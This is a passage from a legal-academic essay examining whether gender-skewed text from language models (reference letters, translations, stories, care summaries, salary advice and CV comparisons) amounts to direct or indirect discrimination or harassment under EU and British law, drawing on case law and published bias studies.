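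In *Dekker*, pregnancy was a proxy for sex, meaning a feature that stands in for it. Weerts and colleagues apply this idea to software in two steps. The first, proxy capacity, requires an inextricable link between sex and some criterion in the model. The second, proxy use, requires that this criterion significantly influenced how the system treated the person. A model that could infer someone's sex but does not use that information does not discriminate directly.

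It is unsettled how closely a criterion must match a protected characteristic for its use to be direct discrimination. British courts require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people of pension age swim free, when the pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men. Everyone aged 60 to 64 who had to pay was a man, so this was direct discrimination, even though the council only wanted to help pensioners. The EU Court has been less strict. In *WABE* (2021), it held that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs was liable to be direct religious discrimination, although some people wear large signs for political reasons.

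The Anna and Adam letters fit this analysis well. "She" and "he" correspond to sex almost by definition, and a first name like Anna does so nearly as closely. Changing only the name also tests directly for proxy use, without looking inside the model. Weerts and colleagues mention a language model producing sexist text as a possible form of less favourable treatment.

One pair of letters is not enough proof, because the software's wording is partly random and two letters for Anna would differ as well. Suppose that, for the same CV, 60% of the letters for Anna are lukewarm, compared with 40% of those for Adam. Of every 60 lukewarm letters for Anna, 40 might have been lukewarm anyway, so the name may have made the difference in only 20. A woman with one such letter could not show that her sex probably caused it. But the figures should shift the burden of proof to the company, which would struggle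 to show that sex played no part. She could also argue that the worse odds are themselves the less favourable treatment. An employer who made women draw lots from a box with fewer winning tickets than the men's would be discriminating against all of them, including those who won.

Career breaks are different because some men take them. A break makes it more likely, but not certain, that the person is a woman, and Weerts and colleagues think direct discrimination requires something close to certainty. However, if the system reacts specifically to the words "maternity leave", *Dekker* applies almost exactly. An investigator could test for this by replacing "maternity leave" with a sabbatical of the same length and seeing whether the letter improves.

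Between these two cases are combinations of features, which Weerts and colleagues call complex proxies. Attendance at a particular school may not reveal a person's sex with certainty, but if the school admitted only boys until some year, attendance plus an age above a certain limit identifies men. A language model can combine far more clues. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports that after researchers had removed names and pronouns from letters for a US medical training programme, models could still guess applicants' gender with up to 68% accuracy, partly from words like "emotional". This shows that the letters still contained clues to gender, but the link is far from inextricable, and nobody knows how complex a proxy a court would accept.

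The second kind of direct discrimination depends on someone's reasons, and the most important EU case concerns electricity meters. CHEZ, a Bulgarian power company, put meters six to seven metres up on pylons in districts where mostly Roma people lived, and below two metres elsewhere. It said this prevented tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in one of the Roma districts and could not read her meter, complained. She was not Roma, but in 2015 the Court of Justice held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered from the measure alongside her neighbours.

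The Court of Justice left it to the Bulgarian court to decide whether CHEZ had discriminated directly, meaning that it had introduced or kept the high meters for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most inhabitants. The judges pointed to evidence of such reasons. CHEZ had said that Roma people did most of the tampering, which suggested a stereotype, and it had offered no proof because it considered the matter common knowledge. If ethnic origin was not the reason, the practice would still be indirect discrimination unless CHEZ could justify it. McCrudden asked in *The New Architecture of EU Equality Law after CHEZ* whether the Court had reconceptualised the two forms of discrimination. At the least, the judgment means that the same practice can be direct or indirect discrimination, depending on why a company acted.

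Under the reasoning in *CHEZ*, some versions of the career-break scenario would be direct discrimination, for example if an employer told the system to mark down breaks because he thinks mothers are less committed. The criterion is neutral on its face, but the reason for it is a stereotype about women. It is less clear what happens if nobody gave that instruction and the model learned the pattern from old references by managers who thought that way. If the company found out and kept the system because replacing it costs money, it would be knowingly maintaining the practice, but its reason would be the cost.

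The argument for direct discrimination is weakest for the translator. A female doctor could say that the translation would have been right if she had been a man. British courts have rejected a similar argument. In *B v A*, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended, and she argued that she would have kept her job if she had been a man. The tribunal held that he dismissed her because of the breakup and that her sex was only part of the background. The translator had no information about the doctor's sex, so her sex cannot have been the reason it used "he".

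*CHEZ* gives the doctor a slightly better argument. Nikolova did not need to be Roma, since it was enough that Roma origin was the reason for the measure. The doctor could likewise argue that a belief about sex, that doctors are men, produced the "he", whoever the sentence was about. The phrase "for a reason related to a prohibited ground", used by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, might cover this. But she would still have to show that the system treated her less favourably than a male doctor, and it used "he" for both.

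### One model for everyone

The opposing argument is that a provider offers the same product to everybody, so its use is a neutral practice and any unequal result is indirect discrimination. Campbell and Smith's *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (2022) supports this by defining direct discrimination as treating a person adversely while regarding her protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. This definition does not require malice, but the characteristic must count as a reason. An employer using a letter-writing system may not know that it praises Adam more, and it is doubtful that software regards anything as a reason.

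The definition conflicts with *James v Eastleigh*, at least on a simple reading, since the council did not regard being a man as a reason to charge anyone. It also conflicts with the British rule that a manager's unconscious bias can be direct discrimination, though Kelly-Lyth notes that the EU Court has not recognised that rule as explicitly. Weerts and colleagues set aside the subjective kind of direct discrimination because judges have developed it intuitively for human minds and it offers no test applicable to a machine.

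Treating the system as a neutral practice can help claimants. Kelly-Lyth writes that using an algorithm can easily count as a provision, criterion or practice. In her example, an employer scores applicants with a model that has learned to favour people who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. If women tend to do these things less, a rejected woman can begin an indirect discrimination claim without explaining why the model favours these traits.

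The career-break scenario is also most naturally read as indirect discrimination. The name-swap test would show no difference, because Anna and Adam would get equally unenthusiastic letters if both had taken three years off. The disadvantage appears only when women applicants are compared with men as groups, because more of the women have taken breaks.

Indirect discrimination fits the Anna and Adam letters badly. Hacker and colleagues suggest that a generative system could be treated as neutral, just as a nightclub's decision to employ bouncers is neutral even if some bouncers occasionally discriminate directly. The comparison is fair, but a bouncer who turns women away has still discriminated directly, and the neutral decision to hire him does not change that. A woman he turned away could complain about him, about the club's system of bouncers, or about both.

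The definition of neutrality in *CHEZ* supports the same conclusion. An apparently neutral practice relies on factors "different from and not equivalent to" the protected characteristic, and a system that reacts to "she" relies on something equivalent to sex. Classifying scenario (a) as indirect discrimination would also have the odd result that the company could try to justify writing different references for identical CVs, while an employer who did the same by hand could not.

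Hacker and colleagues derive a test for direct discrimination from two EU rulings on employers' public remarks. A statement qualifies only if it is public, relates to an employer's actual recruitment policy and has a decisive influence on hiring. A chatbot's general remark about women would rarely meet this test. They do not think such a remark is indirect discrimination either, because an openly stereotyped statement is not apparently neutral. Many stereotypes therefore fall outside both categories, though a recruiter's letter-writing system is much more closely connected to hiring than a general chatbot is.

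For the translator, indirect discrimination through a neutral practice is a better reading than direct discrimination. The rule "write 'he' for every doctor" applies to all doctors but misgenders every woman and no man, which is the largest possible disparity. The rule can count as neutral even though it produces a masculine word, because the word "doctor" triggers it regardless of the sex of the person in the sentence, and *CHEZ* requires only that a practice be neutral ostensibly, or at first glance.

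It is harder to say whether the wrong pronoun is a disadvantage. In the 2018 *Sparkasse* case, a woman objected to bank forms that used the masculine word for "customer". Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that she had suffered no disadvantage, because in ordinary German usage the masculine form can include people of any sex. A translation into German that uses the masculine for an unknown doctor would probably not count as a disadvantage either. In English, however, a reader who sees "he" in a sentence about a particular doctor will normally assume that the doctor is a man. The German court relied on its view of common usage, so its conclusion could change as the language does.

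### No neutral baseline

A third group of scholars thinks that generated text fits neither category. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, argue that courts identify discrimination by comparing a practice with what a non-discriminatory process would look like. In their view, generative AI has no neutral point of comparison because the skew is in the model's starting point. They also argue that even disparate impact law needs an identifiable practice that a court can isolate and strike down, like the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. In a language model, the skew comes from billions of numerical settings that nobody can examine one by one.

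This objection matters little in scenario (a), where Adam's letter is the baseline. His letter need not be neutral in some deeper sense, because a direct discrimination claim depends only on whether Anna's letter is worse than his and why.

A claim based on the career-break scenario also remains possible, because a tester can add or remove the break and compare the letters, which isolates the criterion without examining the model's internals. If that failed, the claimant could challenge the use of the whole system, as Kelly-Lyth proposes. Similarly, the US Civil Rights Act has since 1991 let claimants treat an employer's decision-making process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. Abiri and Towfigh are right that no single setting in the model is to blame, but the law does not always require claimants to identify one.

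The argument is more persuasive about the translator. If a Turkish sentence does not reveal the doctor's sex, "he" and "she" are both guesses, and a translator that alternated between them would be wrong about half the time. Using "they" would avoid the mistake in English but is harder in Spanish, where the noun usually needs a gender. When the sentence is about a real person, there is still a baseline, because she can say which word was right. A story about an invented doctor has no right answer and no male comparator, so the objection is much harder to meet.

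## Can a text discriminate when no particular woman loses anything by it?

Under European law, a stereotyped text is usually not discrimination if no woman loses anything by it. But an employer that publicly says it will not hire a certain group discriminates even if nobody can name a victim, and a degrading remark can be harassment even if the person who hears it loses nothing. Most stereotyped chatbot text fits neither exception, because it neither excludes women from anything nor degrades them severely enough to count as harassment.

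Suppose a chatbot writes thousands of short stories set in hospitals, in which nearly all the nurses are women and nearly all the surgeons are men. (Recent models include more women than this, but the order of jobs by share of women in their stories still largely matches people's stereotypes.) Each story is harmless alone, and no hospital has turned a woman away because of them.

### Demeaning text and lopsided text

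Hacker and colleagues distinguish two kinds of discriminatory output from generative AI. One is demeaning and abusive content, such as an insult, which can do harm in a single text. In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested Google's chatbot Bard on 100 false or harmful narratives. Bard wrote text promoting 96 of them, including the sentence "I believe that men are naturally better suited for leadership roles". In 78 cases it added nothing to contradict the claim.

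Inadequate representation, by contrast, shows only when someone counts many outputs. If a system makes 90% of its surgeons men, a user who asks for one story and gets a male surgeon learns almost nothing about the skew, since an even-handed system would write a man half the time. Ten male surgeons in a row would be strong evidence, because an even-handed system would produce such a run only about once in a thousand attempts. But even the skewed system would produce it only about a third of the time, and few people ask for ten stories about surgeons. Readers would therefore struggle to notice the pattern, let alone prove it.

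The four scholars applied EU law to each type of output in a 2024 draft for *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI* (Hacker, Engel and colleagues, 2026). Hacker withdrew one online copy of the draft over licence rights, not because of its content.

| Output | Example | Direct discrimination? | Harassment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative statement | "Women should not be hired" | Generally no | Possible |
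| Hate speech | Incitement to hatred of a group | Yes, if tied to a decision such as hiring | Yes |
| Harmful stereotype | "Men are more boring than women" | Generally no | Generally no |
| Inadequate representation | Nearly all surgeons are men | Generally no | Generally no |
| Non-inclusive language | The masculine word for every customer | Generally no | Generally no |
| Misclassification | Photo software labels Black people as gorillas | Disputed | Possible |

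Hacker and colleagues call stereotypes a hard case because they fall outside harassment, direct discrimination and indirect discrimination. The remark about boring men, for example, is too mild to create a hostile environment.

The hospital stories are a harder case still, because no single story generalises about women and the stereotype appears only in the proportions across the stories. Even if a claimant treated the whole chatbot as a neutral practice, she would still have to show a disadvantage that the law recognises, and she has lost nothing because of the stories.

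### Harm by allocation and harm by representation

Researchers who study bias distinguish allocative harm, in which people get different opportunities or resources because of a protected characteristic, from representational harm, which comes from an inaccurate or stereotyped portrayal. *Fairness & Privacy in an Age of Generative AI* (Xiang, 2024) gives examples of both. Amazon scrapped résumé-filtering software in 2018 after discovering that it systematically penalised women, which is allocative harm. Bloomberg found that women made up only 3% of the judges in AI-generated images, although 34% of US judges are women. This is representational harm, because the images misrepresented who judges are even though no judge lost her post because of them.

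Discrimination law mostly deals with allocation. Bilka's part-timers lost a pension and Hoogendijk lost a benefit, and the courts could compare what women and men received. According to Xiang, US law has no direct protection against representational harm. EU law comes close to this position because it requires a particular disadvantage.

A claimant might argue that the portrayal will cause a loss later, for instance because girls who read the hospital stories become less likely to train as surgeons. She would not have to wait for this to happen, but she would have to separate the effect of the stories from the effects of television, school and family, and it is hard to see how she could. Hacker and colleagues expect the link to be too tenuous in many cases.

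Xiang also warns that the effect could compound if developers train new models largely on text and images from older ones. Uncommon cases may gradually disappear, until almost no female judges are left. This prediction assumes careless training. Developers can counteract the effect through post-training, which can raise the number of women, as it did in OLMo 3.

The alternative is to treat the portrayal as an injury in itself. Hacker and colleagues recommend extending EU law in this direction, and their model is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against racially segregated public schools. The Court reasoned that segregated schools harmed Black children even when buildings, teachers and curricula were equal, because separation produced a "feeling of inferiority as to their status in the community". Hacker and colleagues use the case to show that the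 law can recognise an injury that nobody can measure in money or places, without equating segregation with biased software.

*Brown* supports that point, but it does not extend to the hospital stories. School authorities had assigned each child in the case to a school because of race, so every child could identify something the state had done to him or her. A woman who reads a chatbot's story about a male surgeon cannot say that the chatbot treated her in any particular way.

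A German consumer case has the same limit. In 2021 a regional court in Frankfurt held that the railway company Deutsche Bahn had discriminated directly by making online customers choose between "Mr" and "Ms", which forced non-binary people to deny their identity. The injury was intangible, but it affected people who had to fill in the form.

A comparison becomes possible again if the chatbot has been told whom it is writing for. In the bedtime-story experiment, models used slightly fewer words about acting and achieving in stories for daughters than in stories for sons. A girl who gets a tamer story than her brother has a comparator, unlike the reader of the hospital stories. But it is doubtful whether a court would regard a difference of less than one word per story as less favourable treatment.

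### Statements with no identified victim

The Court of Justice has ruled three times on public remarks about an employer's hiring where no individual victim had brought the case, in *Feryn* (2008), *Asociația Accept* (2013) and *NH* (2020). In *Feryn*, a director of a Belgian sales and installation company said publicly that the firm was hiring but would not take "immigrants". The Belgian equality body brought the case, claiming that the company's recruitment policy was discriminatory (Equal Rights Trust, *Discrimination without an Actual Victim in ECJ Judgment*). The European Court of Justice (2008) held that such a statement is direct discrimination even without an identifiable complainant. The statement also creates a presumption that the employer's recruitment policy is discriminatory, which the employer has to disprove (New Law Journal, *Centrum voor gelijkheid van kansen en voor racismbestrijding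 v Firma Feryn NV*, 2008).

*NH v Associazione Avvocatura per i diritti LGBTI* (2020) concerned an Italian lawyer who said in a radio interview that he would not want homosexual people working in his firm. The firm was not recruiting and had no plans to. An association of lawyers that defends LGBTI people sued him for damages and won in two Italian courts. He appealed to the Supreme Court of Cassation, which referred questions to the Court of Justice.

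The EU Court of Justice held that EU law on access to employment covered his remarks, provided that their link to the firm's recruitment was not hypothetical. According to the Court's press release, *Homophobic statements constitute discrimination in employment and occupation* (2020), the judges relied on *Asociația Accept* in holding that the speaker need not have the legal power to hire anyone, as long as people may perceive him as having a decisive influence on recruitment. The Court also held that states may let associations sue where there is no identifiable injured party, though EU law does not require them to.

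These rulings are of limited help with the hospital stories. In both *Feryn* and *NH*, the Court did not need a named victim because people tend not to apply to a firm that says it will not have them. It was therefore easy to infer that job opportunities had been lost, even if nobody knew who had lost them. *Homophobic Statements and Hypothetical Discrimination* (Passalacqua, 2020) describes the *NH* ruling as expanding the directive's scope, but even the expanded scope depends on a link to employment. A story about a male surgeon does not indicate that any hospital refuses to hire women.

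The rulings would matter more for a chatbot on an employer's own careers page. If it told a woman that the firm's engineering jobs suit men better, she could reasonably take this as the firm's view and not apply. The conversation would be private, unlike the remarks in *Feryn* and *NH*. But Hacker and colleagues argue that repetition can make a private remark effectively public, because a user can assume that the same system is telling other people the same thing.

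A careers chatbot would be harder to challenge if it merely chose a man for every example of an engineer. It would not state any policy of the firm's, although women might still infer one.

### Harassment

A harassment claim does not require a lost job, a refused service or a comparator. Under the EU directives, harassment is unwanted conduct related to a protected ground such as sex, with the purpose or effect of violating a person's dignity and of creating "an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment". The "and" means a claimant has to show both the violation of dignity and such an environment.

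The hostile environment is the hardest element of harassment to establish for a chatbot. Germany's Federal Labour Court held in 2009 that racist graffiti in a workplace toilet, which the employer had not removed, was not harassment, partly because it affected only a small area of the workplace. Hacker and colleagues think a chatbot is different because conversation is the core of the service. They propose that courts presume that a demeaning remark to one user recurs with others, unless the company proves that it was an outlier. On this basis, they conclude that a chatbot's statement that a protected group should not be hired is harassment.

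The presumption is fair as a rule of evidence, since the company can run its system thousands of times and a user cannot. But it does not settle whose environment the court should consider. Suppose a chatbot makes a degrading remark about women in one conversation out of 10,000. A woman who uses it once a day has less than a 4% chance of seeing such a remark in a year, so her environment hardly changes. But if the service handles 100 million conversations a day, it makes 10,000 such remarks in that time. The legal definition refers to the dignity of "a person", which suggests that the individual woman's experience matters more than the total number of remarks.

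A woman may not have to be the target of a remark to complain about it. In *Coleman v Attridge Law* (2008), the Court of Justice held that the mother of a disabled child could rely on the ban on disability harassment. Hacker and colleagues infer that a member of a group could complain about a remark directed at another member if it affected the complainant severely enough.

The hospital stories would fail at an earlier stage, because a story with a female nurse does not violate anyone's dignity, and a thousand such stories do not make the chatbot a hostile environment. Criminal law would not help either. The EU's 2008 decision on hate speech requires states to punish incitement to hatred over race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. The list does not include sex, though some member states have added other grounds in their own law.

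### What the directives leave out

A woman with a good argument about dignity or disadvantage still needs a law that covers the situation. The EU's sex equality directives apply only in certain areas. Directive 2006/54 covers work, and Directive 2004/113 covers goods and services available to the public, but Article 3(3) of the latter excludes education and the content of media and advertising.

Hacker and colleagues argue that a public chatbot is normally a service, so the law covers its degrading remarks even if they have nothing to do with a job. This is persuasive for a shop's customer assistant, but less so for software that writes stories, articles or advertisements, because its output closely resembles the content that Article 3(3) excludes. The directive does not define media. A company would argue that a generated story is media content, and a claimant would reply that the exclusion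 protects publishers and broadcasters, not a private exchange between a customer and a machine. Both readings are possible, and the answer may depend on what the user does with the text.

Directive 2004/113 excludes education, so it would not apply to an app that writes reading exercises for schools, even if the app repeated the hospital pattern to a whole generation of pupils. The EU's directive on race covers education and does not exclude media content, so the same app would face stricter rules about Roma pupils than about girls. National law can fill some of these gaps, and Germany, for example, has extended its rules beyond the areas that EU law requires. Custom software can also fall outside the directives. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a law firm that uses a model to draft individually negotiated contracts. This use is neither a service to the public nor a matter of employment.

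Article 5 of CEDAW covers stereotypes in any field, but it binds only states, so a woman who objects to the stories could not ordinarily use it against the chatbot company.

### Freedom of expression

These gaps partly reflect a choice to leave room for speech. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". States can restrict this freedom to protect the rights of others, but only under strict conditions.

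In *NH*, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the ban limited freedom of expression but found the limit proportionate, because the directive prohibited only statements that constitute discrimination in employment. The judges thought that without the ban, the protection of workers could become illusory, because an employer could announce whom he would not hire and call it a personal opinion or entertainment.

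This reasoning could not justify a ban on stereotyped stories, because such a ban would have no comparable limit. A novelist who uses a chatbot to draft a scene in a 1950s hospital may need male surgeons and female nurses, and a satirist may want the stereotype in order to mock it. The law currently requires a link to a disadvantageous act or a toxic environment, which Hacker and colleagues regard as one way of balancing open debate against the protection of groups. They also note that US law gives freedom of speech more weight than European law does, including for companies' commercial speech.

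Although a chatbot has no opinions and therefore no freedom of expression, the user and the company do, and readers have a right to receive what they ask for. Any rule could better respect these rights if it applied only to requests that leave a character's sex open. A user who asks for "a story about a surgeon" without mentioning sex has expressed no preference that the rule could override, and she could still get a male surgeon by asking for one. This limit would protect the novelist. It would not fully answer the company, which could say that the design of its product is its own expression, but a company that never decided to make surgeons male would find this hard to argue.

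### Who would decide what is balanced

Even a rule limited to open requests would need a standard for how many fictional surgeons should be women, such as half or the proportion in the real workforce. If Parliament chose the standard, the state would be prescribing how fiction should portray society. Few people would want a government they disagreed with to have that power.

This worry has some basis in German politics. In 2023 the education minister of Saxony-Anhalt prohibited gender-inclusive signs, such as an asterisk inside a noun, in schools. Bavaria followed in March 2024 with a ban covering schools and public agencies. Authorities that can require inclusive wording can also forbid it. Hacker and colleagues point out that such laws might one day make some inclusive AI output unlawful.

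Companies have also struggled to achieve balance voluntarily. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers and Black American Founding Fathers, apparently because it was following an instruction, hidden from users, to vary the people it showed. A legal duty with penalties might encourage more mistakes like this.

Supporters of regulation can answer that developers already affect how many women appear in outputs when they choose the training text and the answers that raters reward. Leaving the default alone is therefore not neutral, because it preserves the results of these private decisions. That is a good reason to make companies explain their choices, but it does not show that the state would choose better.

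Hacker and colleagues accept much of the objection. They consider mandatory inclusive content largely unsuitable for general law, partly because people disagree about what is inclusive and partly because of free speech. They suggest a "corridor" of permissible output instead. The law would require providers to let the organisations that use their systems choose how inclusive the text should be, above a minimum level and with toxic or discriminatory content filtered out.

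The corridor would leave room for different views, but someone would still have to set the minimum. A low minimum would let most stereotyped stories pass, while a high one would become the official standard that the proposal is meant to avoid.

A duty to test systems and publish the results would interfere less with speech, because it would not dictate what any story says. It would also give women evidence that they cannot collect themselves. Its usefulness would depend on the tests, and *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2025) argues that current methods of measuring bias do not match what regulators are trying to prevent. A company could therefore publish a good score for a system that discriminates once people use it.

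## What if the text affects a decision about a real woman?

A woman who loses care, pay or an interview because of a generated text has suffered the kind of disadvantage that discrimination law recognises, so her main difficulty is proof. Researchers have shown that some models describe, advise and rank people differently when only the gender changes, but they have not traced the effect of these differences on decisions by real officials, employers or users. Equality bodies can act without such evidence. In 2025 the Dutch and French bodies both found that Meta's software for showing job advertisements discriminated indirectly by sex, after campaigners tested it from the outside.

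### Summaries of care records

Older people's care records can go back decades, and care managers rarely have time to read them in full. Some services in Britain and the United States now use language models to summarise them. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether such summaries differ by gender, using real notes on the needs of 617 people from one London council, whose average age was 82. A model rewrote each note to swap the person's gender, keeping everything else the same. Four models then summarised both versions at six different lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

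Two of the models, from 2019, served as a benchmark. Of the two from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, while Google's Gemma showed many. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times about men and once about women, "unable" 373 times about men and 276 about women, and "complex" 167 times about men and 105 about women. From one record, it described a man with "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" and a woman who was "independent and able to maintain her personal care". In another pair, it listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for the man but wrote "health complications" for the woman.

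To test whether Gemma had invented the men's illnesses, Rickman checked the summaries against the original notes for 54 medical terms. About 1.6 million checks across the four models found only 18 invented terms. The difference therefore came mainly from leaving things out of the women's summaries.

The average gap was small. Gemma's summaries of men contained 4.7% more words about physical health and 8.1% more about mental health than its summaries of women. For physical health, that is about 4.1 words per summary for men and 3.9 for women, so many pairs of summaries probably read much alike. The harm would fall on women whose summaries happened to omit a diagnosis or describe them as coping.

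Councils allocate care by need. A manager who reads that a woman is independent "despite her limitations" may give her fewer hours than a man with the same record, or put her lower on the list. In Britain the Equality Act 2010 covers public services as well as jobs, so a court could count lost hours as a disadvantage. Since the two records differ only in gender, the woman could plead direct discrimination, and her claim would resemble Anna's complaint about her reference letter. Rickman expects that meeting the person would correct some of the impression left by a summary, but thinks it optimistic to rely on this to remove the whole effect.

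The result for Gemma also needs some caution, because Rickman used a small version of the model and notes of no more than 500 words. A council buying software in late 2026 would probably get a newer model. The result for Llama 3 matters just as much in a legal dispute, because it means a council could have summarised the same records without any measurable gap.

### Advice on what salary to request

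A woman who asks for salary advice reads the text herself and decides whether to act on it. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent language models 86,000 requests for negotiation advice. In the first 6,000, the user mentioned being a woman or a man, and the models recommended $2,408 more for men on average. In the other 80,000, only a first name and matching pronouns indicated gender, while the job and qualifications stayed the same. All four models recommended more for men, by an average of $5,820. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. Llama was the oldest of the four, so a woman could not protect herself by choosing a newer model.

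The models also suggested different priorities to women and men. In the open-ended advice, 80% of the mentions of childcare support appeared in answers to women, and 61% of the mentions of stock options in answers to men. When the models ranked a fixed list of 25 job terms, the odds of ranking remote or hybrid work higher were 2.32 times as great for women as for men, and the odds for stock options were 0.61 times as great. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults which of the 25 terms they associated with a breadwinner and which with a caregiver. The differences between the models' answers to men and women followed those ratings closely, although no user had mentioned children.

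An earlier experiment found similar differences in salary advice. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four models what salary to request for junior and senior jobs in five fields in Denver, repeating each request 30 times. They compared the answers for women and men, for four ethnic groups, and for expatriates, migrants and refugees. Of the 400 comparisons, 111 showed a significant difference. Only 40 of the 400 were between women and men, so the total is weak evidence of how often gender alone made a difference. More worryingly for users, an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may already know a user's sex, so a woman can get the lower figure without mentioning her sex.

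A modest gap can add up to a large loss. If an employer pays what each candidate asks, and a woman asks for $5,820 a year less than a man would have, she will have earned about $67,000 less after ten years with annual raises of 3%. Employers do not always pay what candidates ask, and some women will ignore the advice.

She may not need to prove a lower salary, though. A human careers adviser who quoted lower figures to women would be giving them a worse service, whether or not they followed the advice. Directive 2006/54 covers access to vocational guidance and Directive 2004/113 covers services to the public, but a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer falls within either. The different priorities would be much harder to challenge. Parental leave is worth negotiating for, so a woman who reads that advice has no reason to think anything is wrong. As Born and colleagues point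 out, she cannot see what a man in her position would have read, whereas an employer can compare the terms it offers to women and men.

Born and colleagues consider the objection that the models are only predicting what women and men tend to want. They answer that applying a group's average to a person who has expressed no preference is statistical discrimination even if the average is accurate. Whether a company could use that accuracy as a defence depends on the rules on justification.

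### Choosing between CVs

In tests where a model picks one of two job applicants, women usually do better than men. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He then repeated each test with the names swapped, so neither sex could have the better CV overall. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 usable answers, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 chose women more often than men, and adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and gave each label to men and women equally often, the preference disappeared.

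Most other tests of this kind also found a preference for women. *Fragile preferences* reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time, and *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, reviews earlier work that often found the same preference. But the Japanese study also mentions an experiment in which advertisements for male-dominated jobs stressed leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT carried that framing into its assessments of candidates. *FAIRE* (2025), which scored CVs, found no single direction, with GPT-4o giving slightly higher scores to men in IT and to women in human resources.

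On Rozado's figures, a man who missed an interview would have a better claim than a woman. Men's success rate was 76% of women's (43.1 divided by 56.9), below the four-fifths threshold that American agencies treat as a warning sign. The EU directives protect men as fully as women, though CEDAW does not. A woman who suspects that an employer's software rejected her therefore needs evidence about that system rather than general research, much of which suggests that the software would have favoured her.

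She also needs to know how the employer used the software. When the models Rozado tested scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, women scored negligibly higher, and no single model showed a significant gap. The same software could therefore be nearly unbiased when an employer scores applicants one by one but biased when an employer compares them in pairs.

The order of the CVs had a larger effect than gender. The models Rozado tested chose whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time, and in *Fragile preferences* GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the favoured position in 92.8% of the comparisons between a woman and a man. Order is unrelated to sex if the employer lists applicants at random. But if the employer sorts them by years of continuous employment, women with career breaks appear lower down. Sorting would then be a neutral practice that leads to fewer interviews for women, and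 a test that only swaps names would not detect it.

Being preferred for a job does not guarantee equal pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made matched male and female versions of 2,484 anonymised CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary for each. Each model answered once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The male versions got a higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. A woman could therefore get the interview but a lower salary offer, as *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* also suggested.

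The male and female CVs that Keita and colleagues used differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptions such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. To separate the effects, they gave some men the female-coded words and some women the male-coded ones in 300 of the CVs. Male-coded words raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models in the recruiter's role but in only one of four in the expert's. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap.

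This experiment comes close to separating direct from indirect discrimination. A model that sets lower pay because the CV says "Mrs" and "she" is reacting to sex itself. If it sets lower pay because the CV says "empathetic", it is applying a criterion that a man could also meet, and a claimant would have to show that women's CVs contain such words more often. The experiment cannot show this, because the researchers inserted the words. It also doesn't prove that the model's own prose is biased. The models' short recommendations used warmer words for women and fewer words about assertiveness, but they largely repeated what the CVs said.

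### The step that researchers have not tested

None of these studies observed a person who lost something. In each case, somebody would still have to act on the text.

| Generated text | Who would have to act on it | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a care record | The care manager | Fewer hours or a longer wait |
| Salary advice | The woman, and then the employer | Lower pay |
| Choice between two CVs | The employer | No interview |

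The link between the text and the decision is most direct for the CVs, because the model names a candidate and a busy recruiter only has to agree. It is less direct for care, since a professional normally meets the person as well as reading the summary. It is least certain for salary advice, which has to influence the woman's request, and the request then has to influence the offer. Born and colleagues cite decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation affect how it ends, but they did not test whether users adopt a chatbot's figure, and they call for studies that do.

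Researchers could easily design an experiment to test whether the wording affects care decisions. They could give care managers one summary from each of Rickman's pairs, chosen at random, and ask how many hours of care the person needs. If managers allocated the same hours whichever version they read, the differences in wording would matter much less. If they allocated fewer hours to the women, a claimant would have most of the evidence she needs to link the wording to a disadvantage.

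The law does not always require proof of the full link between the text and an actual disadvantage, since a claimant can also challenge a practice that *would* cause one. A woman who wants compensation for lost hours will still have to show that she lost them.

### An invented claim

Suppose that in one year 500 women and 500 men ask a council for help at home. The council uses a language system to summarise every application, and its managers decide from the summaries. They refuse 90 women and 60 men. One of the refused women claims indirect discrimination. She can easily identify the practice, because the council decides every application from a generated summary. She then has to show that this practice puts women at a particular disadvantage.

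| | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's | The same ratio in *Seymour-Smith* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90 of 500 (18%) | 60 of 500 (12%) | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| Approved | 410 of 500 (82%) | 440 of 500 (88%) | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Her lawyer will say that women were 50% more likely than men to be turned away, a worse result than in *Seymour-Smith*, the British case about unfair dismissal. The council's lawyer will say that women succeeded at 93% of the men's rate, which is closer to equality than in *Seymour-Smith* and well above the American four-fifths threshold. Both figures are correct for the same 1,000 people, so if a judge looked at only one ratio, the choice of ratio could decide the case.

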